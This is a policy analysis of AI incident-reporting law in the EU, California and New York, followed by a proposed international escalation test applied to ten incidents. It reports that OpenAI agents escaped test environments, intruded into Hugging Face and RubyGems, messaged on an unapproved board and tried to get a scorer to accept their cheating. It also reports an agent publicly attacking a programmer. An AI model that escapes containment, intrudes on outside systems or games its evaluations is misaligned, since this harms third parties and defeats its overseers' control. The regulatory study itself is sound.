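These deadlines are outer limits. Under Article 73, a provider should report as soon as it finds that its AI system is reasonably likely to have caused the incident, and its first report can be incomplete. Under the Code, a provider follows its initial report with updates to the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

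The deadlines run from the day a company learns of the problem, so a company that discovers an incident after a year has as long to report it as one that notices at once. If the law had covered the false tip to the Philadelphia police, the 72 days before Anthropic found it would not have counted toward the deadline. Look-back reviews can therefore create legal duties for the companies that conduct them. Providers of high-risk systems will also have to monitor them after sale, which reduces the advantage of not looking for incidents, but the Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on how to do so.

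### When Article 73 takes effect

Many web pages, including the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*, give August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. That date is still correct in a narrow sense. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, but it postponed only three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it has applied since 2 August 2026.

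The rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed. They start to apply on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, Article 73 probably covers no systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives these later dates for high-risk obligations in general, and they are a better guide for companies than August 2026.

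Even after those dates, a system already on the market will generally stay exempt unless its design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Act leaves cars almost entirely to EU vehicle law, so a robotaxi crash in Europe would not require a report under Article 73.

The duty to report incidents involving the most capable models took effect much earlier, in August 2025. But the Commission could not investigate, order changes or impose fines for the first year, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* explains. It gained these powers on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

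Fines under the EU AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) quotes Edwin Weijdema, an executive at Veeam, who expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

### Who receives an EU report

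Providers of high-risk systems normally report to the market surveillance authority, a national product regulator, in the country where the incident happened. The July amendment made an exception for providers that build both the model and the system, and for providers of systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. These providers will report to the AI Office, which must promptly inform the relevant national authority.

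Suppose OpenAI and a small Dutch company both sell hiring software that runs on the same OpenAI model. If both products began to reject older applicants because of a fault in the model, OpenAI would report to the AI Office and the Dutch company to national authorities. National authorities must notify the Commission of serious incidents, so the Commission should eventually have both reports, but it would still have to recognise that they described one recurring failure.

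For the companies it supervises directly, the AI Office can demand documents, inspect premises and order a company to preserve data. Preservation orders could be especially useful after agent incidents, because investigators need logs that a company might otherwise delete. If a company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

The Commission has not made the definition much clearer. It published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists the final guidance among the Commission's tasks for 2026, but the Commission's own page still has the draft.

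### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report "critical safety incidents", which Sidhu and colleagues divide into four kinds, following the law:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
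2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to produce such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only the fourth kind of report does not require actual harm. The theft of a leading model's weights triggers a report only if someone is injured as a result, whereas the EU Code requires a provider to report such a theft within five days even if nobody is injured.

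Developers report to California's Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates the state's response to disasters. The office also takes reports from the public and can pass information to the governor, the legislature and the federal government. It cannot impose fines, which the attorney general and the courts handle. From January 2027, it must publish an anonymised summary of the incidents every year.

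New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set a much higher threshold, tying safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. In 2026 legislators amended it to adopt California's definition, but with a shorter reporting deadline and a different kind of recipient for the reports.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
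|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Any of the four kinds of critical safety incident | The same definition |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for 24-hour reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
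| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU and California would treat deaths linked to chatbots differently. Under the EU Code, a provider that thought its model had probably contributed to a suicide would have ten days to report it. California's definition covers deaths that result from stolen model weights, catastrophic risks or loss of control, and a death that results from a chatbot's bad advice doesn't easily fit any of these. Even in the EU, the provider is the first to judge whether its model caused a death, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's.

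### China and the US federal government

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reports that only China and the EU had adopted incident reporting requirements for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires companies to give users a way to report problems and to report any "illegal content" to the government. This duty depends on what a system produces, so a single illegal answer could require a report even if it harmed nobody. China's separate rules for reporting cybersecurity incidents cover AI companies along with other network operators.

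The US federal government has no general reporting requirement for AI incidents. Members of Congress have proposed voluntary reporting systems, and President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan recommends building federal capacity to respond to AI incidents, though Wei and Heim read this recommendation as mainly about security. Regulators of particular industries set the federal reporting duties that exist, as NHTSA does in its order on car crashes.

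### What the companies reported in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their agents' attacks before they told the public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express. Commission officials said the companies would provide more information, and left open whether the Commission would follow up formally.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office but filed no formal report on RubyGems, the software registry that suspended sign-ups in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv in September (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). By then, independent security researchers had published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry, partly by trying to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems but said they had carried out harmless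 tasks and collected public information. It could not confirm that they had tried to exploit any flaw.

OpenAI also did not report the agents that took over the German-language wiki. Euractiv suggests the company may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly. This reading is defensible because the law doesn't make clear how serious an incident has to be.

The Hugging Face attack is a borderline case under the four harms alone, because nobody died, the agents only simulated their destructive commands, and the company contained the intrusion within days. It fits the Code much better, as a serious cybersecurity breach. RubyGems' suspension of sign-ups was reversible, so it probably doesn't qualify on its own. But if the researchers are right about the attempted exploit, OpenAI would need a good argument that it wasn't a reportable cyberattack. The wiki has the weakest case for a report,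 since the agents mainly created unwanted pages on a nearly abandoned site.

California's law would probably have produced even fewer reports. None of these cases is known to have caused death or injury, which leaves only the fourth kind of critical safety incident. OpenAI's agents communicated on an unapproved message board and tried to get a scoring system to accept their cheating. This behaviour would count only if the agents were deceiving OpenAI to get around its controls and this materially increased catastrophic risk. California keeps reports confidential, so the public can't easily find out how developers apply this test.

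### Does the EU law cover models before release?

The Hugging Face attack happened during an internal test, and OpenAI had not released one of the two models involved. *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, presents the case that the Act does not cover the unreleased model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and it defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. On this reading, an unreleased model has no provider, so nobody has a duty to report what it does. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) also questions whether the Act required OpenAI's report.

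The Act also exempts systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This exemption fits the attack less well, because OpenAI develops its models to sell them.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues instead that OpenAI did have to report this attack, though companies may not have to report similar incidents in future. The involvement of a second model supports this view, since the exclusion for unreleased models doesn't obviously apply when a released model also takes part. Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. It would be strange if a company had to manage a risk during development but didn't have to report an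 attack that resulted from it.

A third, weaker argument for coverage is that the agents acted on real systems. The Act generally excludes testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. However, OpenAI had meant to keep the agents in sealed environments, and a court might decide that their escape did not turn a laboratory test into a real-world one.

The Act's wording therefore gives a good case for reporting when a released model is involved, but when every model is unreleased, it favours the developer's case against reporting. This is a poor way to sort incidents, because the intrusion would have harmed Hugging Face equally in either case and laboratories often run their strongest models internally before release. California's law does cover models that a developer uses only internally, but most of its categories require a death or injury.

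The Commission can seek information without settling this dispute. In late August 2026 its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that it had sent requests to developers of the most advanced models. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. 虎嗅网 names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as recipients and mentions more than 30 others, whereas Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission did not identify the recipients. Virkkunen said that some developers had not received a request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

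By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the attacks, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies have models on the European market, so the Commission can at least examine how they manage those models' risks.

### Repeated failures and failures across systems

The EU's definition describes a single failure, "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system". Unlike the OECD's, it does not mention a series of events or multiple systems. California's definition of catastrophic risk is even more restrictive because the deaths or damage must come from one incident. If a model's advice contributed to 60 deaths in 60 separate conversations, those deaths would probably not qualify, although 60 deaths in one attack could.

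Sidhu and colleagues describe a related disagreement over which incidents companies should have to report. Some researchers want every incident reported, including near misses, because harms that look trivial individually may be severe in total. The EU's approach spares companies and regulators many minor reports, but regulators never see most of the events that could reveal a pattern.

The Act accounts for scale mainly through its two-day deadline for reporting a "widespread infringement". The term covers certain breaches of EU law that harm people's collective interests in several member states. If one company's hiring software unlawfully rejected disabled applicants in Spain, France and Poland at the same time, the company might have to report within two days, even though each rejection affected only one person. The rule works less well for common-cause failures. If three companies' products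 failed in the same way because they used the same model, each company might see only a problem in its own country.

The Code of Practice partly covers recurring failures. A provider can describe several similar serious incidents in one report, and should include any related patterns it has found, such as data on near misses. But it has to do this only after one incident has crossed the threshold. Unlike some rules in finance, none of these laws requires a company to count smaller failures together and report them once they add up to a threshold. OpenAI's agents edited the wiki, used RubyGems and communicated in unexpected ways during May, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. With a rule for combining such cases, the AI Office might have learned of them before the attack, provided that OpenAI had recognised what its agents were doing.

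*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the draft guidance on Article 73 assumes one system, one occurrence and a simple chain from cause to harm. In Germany, fuel-pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose, although the companies had not agreed to raise them. In another case, an attacker split a cyberattack into harmless-looking tasks for Claude, so that no single task revealed the plan. The paper proposes that the guidance recognise interactions between systems and harm that builds up over several events.

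Their criticism is fair, but new Commission guidance on the definition would not bring all their examples under Article 73. Fuel-pricing software is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the article would not apply to it unless legislators changed the Act. Better guidance could still help where several high-risk systems contribute to one harm, by making clear that each provider should report even if its system was only part of the cause.

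They also object that the draft gives outsiders no organised way to report. The AI Office has since opened an anonymous channel for people who work with AI providers, and a complaints tool for the public. But the public tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, so it would not have suited the researchers who found OpenAI's agents on RubyGems. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate channel for complaints about the model's provider.

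### Reports for learning and reports for accountability

Wei and Heim argue that the design of an incident reporting system should start from its purpose. A system for learning gathers information to help prevent future failures, while a system for accountability identifies who was responsible and may lead to penalties. They studied nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and health care, and found that few systems do both well. People are less willing to volunteer information about their mistakes to a body that can fine them.

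Their framework has seven parts:

- the purpose of the system;
- who sends and receives reports;
- whether it covers safety, security or rights;
- whether it includes hazards and near misses as well as harm;
- whether reporting is compulsory;
- whether reporters can stay anonymous;
- what happens after a report arrives.

Reporting systems meant for accountability usually need compulsory reports of serious harm to a regulator. Systems meant for learning usually work better with voluntary reports to a body that cannot punish anyone, and they benefit from including near misses because these are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm, so a system limited to serious harm would have missed almost all of them.

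In the EU, reports should both give authorities early warning of harmful patterns and hold providers accountable, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). The reporting threshold suits accountability much better than early warning, since authorities usually hear of a problem only after serious harm has occurred. To reduce the conflict between the two purposes, the Commission states in its reporting template for general-purpose models that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure some companies, but the AI Office, which receives the reports, can also fine companies.

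In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the attorney general brings cases, which partly separates the two roles. The office's annual summaries could help other developers learn from incidents, but so few events meet the reporting threshold that there may be little to summarise.

Compulsory reporting can change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari, which found that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% after states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. The reporting threshold also matters. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap. An unclear threshold may also explain OpenAI's silence about RubyGems, although the company might have had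 good reason to think the event was not serious.

Aviation has the best-known voluntary reporting system. Since 1975, pilots and other aviation workers have sent more than two million reports to a programme run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use them to punish the senders. A similar programme for AI would have suited the agents' activity on the wiki, which revealed a serious weakness in OpenAI's controls but did little damage.

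Copying aviation's voluntary programme for AI would be difficult. The US railway regulator tried the same approach, also with NASA's help, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Wei and Heim think AI developers may be similarly reluctant because they compete intensely and guard information about their models. They also point out that labour unions help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes, and the AI industry has almost no unions.

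## Ten incidents run through an escalation test

The EU, California and New York each decide which failures a company must report to their own authorities, but some failures need action in several countries at once. Escalation means passing an incident to a body with wider authority under a stated rule. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) drafted a rule for international cases in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* and tried it on ten incidents. They based it on the EU and Californian laws and on incident rules from fields such as nuclear safety, banking and public health.

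### Eight criteria and three outcomes

The test is a flowchart that ends in one of three outcomes. "Escalate" calls for an international response, and "alert" sends information or help to other countries or developers. "Discard" means no international action, although a national regulator may still act. An assessor works through eight criteria in order and stops at the first one that settles the outcome:

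1. Did an AI system help cause the incident? If not, the assessor discards it, but doubtful cases stay open while investigators look for more evidence.
2. Does the case belong to an excluded field, such as defence? If so, the assessor discards it.
3. Has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone stolen the weights of a dangerous model, with no confirmation that the theft is contained? Is the developer unable to confirm that it can correct the system or shut it down? Any yes means escalate at once.
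4. Does the incident share a root cause with another recent one? If so, the assessor judges them together as a single incident.
5. Has harm occurred in one of ten categories, and has it reached level 4 or 5 on the AI Incident Tracker's five-level severity scale? If so, escalate.
6. Has harm occurred in two or more countries? If so, escalate. If harm is still spreading across a border, escalate when it is irreversible or when containing it requires action abroad, and otherwise alert.
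7. Has a contained incident left permanent damage that affects other countries? If so, escalate.
8. Would a near miss have reached level 4 or 5, and could the same failure happen in other developers' systems or other countries? If so, alert. If not, discard.

A case therefore escalates if it causes severe harm in one country or milder harm in two. The second criterion has a precedent in nuclear safety, where countries must notify the International Atomic Energy Agency of any accident whose radiation could cross a border, even if its effects at home are mild.

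### The ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents for variety and took nine of them from the AI Incident Database. The set covers four high-risk areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, and large-scale manipulation or psychological harm. It also includes newer problems, such as poisoned training data, and cases that seemed likely to expose weaknesses in the test.

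| Incident | Outcome | Deciding criterion |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked hackers used Claude Code for espionage in several countries (2025) | Escalate | 5, severity |
| People used Grok to make sexualised images of real people (2026) | Escalate | 6, spread |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm (2025 onwards) | Escalate | 6, spread |
| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign (2024–2026) | Escalate | 5, severity as a group |
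| A linked Russian network seeded the internet with false stories for AI models to learn from (from 2024) | Escalate | 5, severity |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed (2026) | Alert | 8, near miss |
| An agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code (2026) | Alert | 8, near miss |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged ricin plot (2025) | Discard | 1, no known AI role |
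| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets in Gaza (2024) | Discard | 2, military use |
| OpenAI did not warn police about a user who later attacked a school in Canada (2026) | Discard | 1, AI not a cause |

The Moltbook case shows what an alert is for. Researchers from the security firm Wiz got into Moltbook's database in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens. An intruder could have used these to impersonate agents, including some with permission to handle money. Moltbook closed the gap within hours, so little harm resulted, but other agent platforms might have the same weakness. Gomez and colleagues also tested a variant in which thieves used the tokens, and that version escalated.

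The discarded cases are more debatable. In the Canadian case, OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's violent conversations with ChatGPT. The company closed the account but did not tell the police, because it saw no credible and imminent risk. The test discards the case because ChatGPT had not helped to cause the attack, though the flagged conversations were a missed chance to prevent it.

The paper contradicts itself on the Israeli case. It says in describing criterion 2 that the framework excludes no field, yet its test rules the case out for being military. Gomez and colleagues estimate the case's severity at 5 and consider it the most severe of the ten. They suggest a "refer out" route, which would at least send such cases to a body that handles military matters.

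### The Grok images, step by step

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is available on his social network, X. In late December 2025 it gained a one-click image-editing tool, according to Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images*. Users soon asked Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, and it posted the results publicly.

Genevieve Oh, an outside researcher who studies deepfakes, analysed what Grok posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and found an average of about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. Gomez and colleagues describe this one-day average as the peak. The next five websites for such images averaged 79 an hour, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026).

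The true peak was probably higher. The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that about 65% of a random sample of 20,000 Grok images from 29 December to 8 January were sexualised. Digital Watch gives an estimate of three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. That estimate averages about 11,400 sexualised images an hour, well above the reported peak, although the two counts may use different definitions of "sexualised".

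The first three criteria are easy to apply. Grok made the images, no exclusion covers them, and none of the immediate triggers applies. At criterion 4, the assessor combines the images into one incident. Gomez and colleagues justify this by pointing to a shared behaviour and pattern of use, though the simplest link is that the same product made all the images.

At criterion 5, the harm counts as malicious content, a violation of rights and an invasion of privacy. A single image might score 2 or 3, but in their discussion Gomez and colleagues score the whole episode 4 or 5, which is enough to escalate. In their detailed record of the case, they score the whole episode only 3, so the case moves on to criterion 6. It escalates there because regulators had opened investigations in at least 12 jurisdictions. Criterion 7 also supports escalation, since nobody can recall images that others have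 copied.

The two scores lead to the same outcome for Grok, but they would not for a smaller case. If a local company's app produced thousands of fake images of people in one country, a score of 4 would escalate the case, while a score of 3 would probably lead assessors to discard it. Combining incidents helps only if assessors know how many level 2 harms add up to level 4, and the paper has no rule for that.

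The images are best classified as a recurring failure on a very large scale. Thousands of users acted separately, but X could stop most of them by changing one product. The AI Incident Database records the episode as one incident, number 1329, which matches the single remedy but does not show the number of victims.

### How regulators responded to Grok

National regulators acted without waiting for an international process. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later (Mann, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, 2026). Ofcom is examining, among other issues, whether X updated its risk assessment before significantly changing its service. It can fine X £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to block the site. By October the investigation had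 reached its decision phase (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026).

The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports that the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. The Commission is investigating under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess their systemic risks every year. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that the case was still open on 3 December and that none of X's three risk reports had mentioned Grok. The Commission has fined only two companies under the Act, according to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*. It fined X in December 2025, before the images spread, and the shopping site Temu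 in May 2026, so neither fine concerns Grok. A separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December 2026.

Grok kept operating in the United States with little government intervention, according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). Other countries demanded data or threatened to suspend the service. X first restricted image editing to paying users. It later blocked edited images of real people in revealing clothing worldwide, and newly generated ones where such images are illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

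The restrictions had a large effect on X. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that about half of Grok's images in a late December sample showed people in minimal clothing, but by 13–14 January the share was below 10%. Grok's website and app could still produce far more explicit images. A formal escalation might therefore have added little to the pressure on X, but it could have been more useful for agreeing on one set of demands that also covered the website and app.

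### Why psychological harm never reached level 4

The psychological harm case covers people who showed signs of delusions, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence while using chatbots from several companies. In the main analysis, this case and the Grok images case each scored 3 in several categories and 4 in none. Gomez and colleagues conclude that the severity criterion is "essentially non-functional" for harms of this kind. Both escalated only because the harm crossed borders.

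None of the scale's ten categories covers psychological harm, and its thresholds for level 4 depend mostly on tangible outcomes. An assessor can count a suicide as physical harm but has nowhere obvious to record humiliation, dependence or a distorted sense of reality. Assessors score each category separately, so no number of 3s adds up to a 4.

The detailed record again gives a different overall score for the chatbot case, a 4, and cites deaths, hospital stays and about 500,000 people affected each week. An assessor who counts the deaths alleged in lawsuits can justify a 4, but one who wants proof of what caused them may stay at 3. The 500,000 figure is weaker support because it counts ChatGPT users who show warning signs, not people the chatbot harmed.

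It would be simpler to treat several scores of 3 as a 4, but one fake image could then count three times, under malicious content, rights and privacy. Gomez and colleagues prefer to have clinicians, developers and policymakers write new severity criteria for psychological harm, which would take longer but would directly address the missing category.

They also want higher scores when the victims are children or otherwise vulnerable, because the current scale scores a fake sexual image of a child the same as one of an adult. They suggest that developers use labels they already attach to accounts, such as a user's predicted age. This would work for a teenager who confides in a chatbot, but it would not have identified the children in Grok's images, because they were in the photographs and may never have had an account.

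### Waiting for confirmed harm

Most of the legal triggers that Gomez and colleagues examined apply only after harm has occurred. This can delay reports of the most dangerous events, because a developer may know that someone has stolen a model but never learn what the thief did with it. Gomez and colleagues argue for immediate escalation when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results.

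Criterion 3 follows a rule from public health. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must always notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of smallpox, wild poliovirus, SARS and new subtypes of human influenza. For other outbreaks, officials ask whether the event is serious, is unusual, could spread internationally, or could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event, even if officials have not confirmed the cause.

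The comparison supports a short list of events that always count, but AI events are harder to recognise than smallpox. A laboratory can test for a virus, but deciding whether someone received "expert-level assistance" with a weapon requires judging what they already knew. The third trigger also depends on the developer noticing a problem. OpenAI could have shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it found the evidence in its logs only after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion.

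None of the ten incidents escalated under criterion 3. The ricin plot would have escalated in a variant where an AI system had helped make the poison, but real investigators would struggle to establish that it had helped. The accused was a doctor with some knowledge of toxicology, and the police and OpenAI would hold any record of what he had asked ChatGPT.

### Counting related incidents together

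If assessors judge incidents one at a time, they can miss harm that is serious only in total. To catch such harm, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial companies to check every month for smaller incidents with the same apparent root cause. If those incidents together meet the criteria for a major incident within six months, the company must treat them as one major incident.

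For example, a bank's payment service might fail three times because of the same software fault, costing €40,000 each time. No single failure would pass DORA's €100,000 threshold for economic impact, but the three together would. The bank would also have to consider other measures, such as how many clients the failures affected and how long they lasted.

Gomez and colleagues adapt this rule in criterion 4. They recognise three kinds of shared root cause, each with its own time limit:

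| Root cause | What the incidents share | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | A model, training dataset or other component | About 30 days |
| Contextual | A way of using AI, or the group of people affected | About 60 days |
| Capability | The same behaviour in different models, such as flattery | About 90 days |

A shared technical cause is the easiest link between incidents to act on, because repairing the shared component would probably prevent more of them. A shared capability is a much looser link, because two companies' chatbots may flatter their users for different reasons. Assessors could apply the failure-mode test to keep groups based on a shared capability from growing too broad.

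The time limits are also short. Investigators took months or years to connect the incidents in the Russian influence campaign, and under the framework, assessors cannot reopen a group when new evidence arrives. DORA allows six months, even though a bank investigating its own systems has a much easier task. A longer limit would group more unrelated incidents together, but assessors could avoid some of that by allowing extra time only when investigators find strong new evidence of a link.

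A provider can usually check for technical causes in its own records. Checking for the other two kinds requires data from several companies, which no central body yet collects. Gomez and colleagues suggest that developers share totals and trends through an industry group such as the Frontier Model Forum. Even this sharing would have missed most of the Russian campaign, because three of its four incidents left no meaningful trace in any AI developer's systems. A French government agency, journalists and independent auditors found the connections.

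### Thresholds that nobody can measure

Some legal thresholds are hard to apply during an incident. For example, the EU AI Act covers breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. Before a developer could detect such breaches automatically, somebody would have to list the relevant duties, decide what counts as a breach of each, and find a sign of it in the developer's data. A developer also can't observe "serious harm to a person's health" if the person stops using the chatbot.

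Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes beforehand and testing them on past incidents. For an image generator, a substitute might be the daily number of edited photographs in which a classifier detects a real person without clothes. This would be quick to check, but it would miss abuse nobody had anticipated. California's threshold for catastrophic risk is also measurable, but it excludes most of the cases in the test. It would be safer to use the substitutes as an early warning and keep the broader legal definition for everything they miss.

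### Harm that never stops

The psychological harm case is a standing condition, a continuing harm with no clear beginning or end. Because people use the same chatbots in many countries, it meets criterion 6 from the day somebody identifies it. If the case is permanently escalated, officials can't use the label to decide when to act. If they start to ignore the case, they may not notice when the harm gets worse.

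Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance limits, which financial companies already use for fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and raises an alarm when losses move outside an agreed range. The Bank of England similarly requires companies to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable. For AI, the reportable event would be an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm.

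Suppose a provider's checks normally find that its chatbot encourages a delusion in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, and a regulator has set the limit at 15. If a new model raises the rate to 18, the provider has to report it. Such a limit should catch a sudden change like the GPT-4o update in April 2025, provided the company measures the right behaviour.

A limit on the rate would miss extra harm that comes only from wider use. The rate could also rise slowly from 10 to 14 over several releases. If the provider then treated 14 as normal and raised its limit to 19, the harm could keep growing indefinitely. Regulators could prevent this by keeping the original baseline and adding a separate limit on total harm.

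Agreed limits also require a shared way of measuring, and the figures OpenAI and Anthropic have published can't be compared. Gomez and colleagues would therefore standardise the categories first, then introduce continuous monitoring, and then set the limits. Until those limits are set, each developer in effect decides for itself how much psychological harm to treat as normal.

### How much ten cases can show

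The test helps find faults in the framework but cannot establish its accuracy. Two of the ten incidents overlap, because the training-data poisoning was part of the Russian influence campaign. Gomez and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, so the five escalations do not suggest that half of all AI incidents need an international response.

They also wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and decided the outcomes. No independent group assessed the same cases, so there is no measure of how often two assessors would agree. The conflicting scores for Grok and for psychological harm suggest that agreement on severity could be poor. The paper considers what evidence would have been available at different times, but its authors knew how each case had developed. An official in the first days of January 2026 would not have known that 12 jurisdictions would investigate Grok.

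The most serious gap is the lack of any test for false alarms, since none of the ten incidents was a routine fault that the framework should discard. Taken literally, criterion 6 escalates any incident with confirmed harm in two countries, however small the harm. If a shop in France and another in Germany each lost money on a mistaken refund because the same chatbot misread a purchase date, the incident would qualify for an international response.

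A written rule should reduce reliance on each assessor's common sense, but assessors would still need it to discard the refunds. A minimum severity for criterion 6, perhaps level 3, would exclude the refunds and still include the Grok incident. A better test would have several independent assessors apply the rule to a random sample from the AI Incident Database, using only the facts known in the first week, and count the serious cases they missed and the minor ones they escalated.

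### Who would receive an escalated case

Gomez and colleagues do not specify which institution would receive an escalated case, or report that any has agreed to. The bodies they describe cover only parts of the problem. EU-CyCLONe, which coordinates the EU's response to large cyber incidents, acts when an incident exceeds one member state's capacity or significantly affects at least two. It might handle the espionage case if the hackers had attacked several EU countries, but it has no authority outside the EU and wouldn't be the right body for the Grok images.

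The WHO could receive a report about a disease outbreak that began with an AI system's advice, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could receive one about a nuclear accident. Whatever part AI had played, the WHO would respond to the disease and the IAEA to the radiation. The commitments that governments have made on AI at summits in Bletchley, Seoul and Paris are voluntary and have no activation thresholds or response procedures.

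Any recipient of these cases would need to know beforehand which countries could handle an AI incident alone, because a lack of capacity is one reason for an alert. In public health, 196 countries use 35 indicators to report every year on their ability to detect and respond to outbreaks. Gomez and colleagues found no equivalent for AI and recommend a similar self-assessment, which governments could begin before they agree who should receive the cases.

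## Trading agents built on similar models: correlated failure

Suppose a thousand investment firms each test an AI trading agent and find that it makes a serious mistake on one day in a hundred. Each firm might reasonably accept that risk. But the danger to the market also depends on whether the agents make their mistakes on the same days, which no firm can find out by testing its own agent.

Agents can fail together in three ways. In a common-cause failure, they share a faulty component or source of information. In contagion, a failure spreads because agents copy or rely on one another's work. In feedback, agents react to one another's actions, and each reaction changes the conditions for the rest. Engineers can repair the shared component in the first case, cut the connections along which the failure spreads in the second, and slow down the interaction in the third.

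### The arithmetic of failing together

Let *N* be the number of agents and *p* the chance that any one of them fails on a given day. Let *r* be the correlation between the failures of any two agents, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. On average a share *p* of the agents fails each day, and the variance of that share is:

p(1 − p) × [r + (1 − r)/N]

To derive this, we count each agent as 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. Each agent then has a variance of p(1 − p), and each pair has a covariance of r × p(1 − p). Adding up the N variances and the N(N − 1) covariances, then dividing by N², gives the formula. As more agents join, the term (1 − r)/N shrinks because independent mistakes tend to cancel out, but the term r stays the same.

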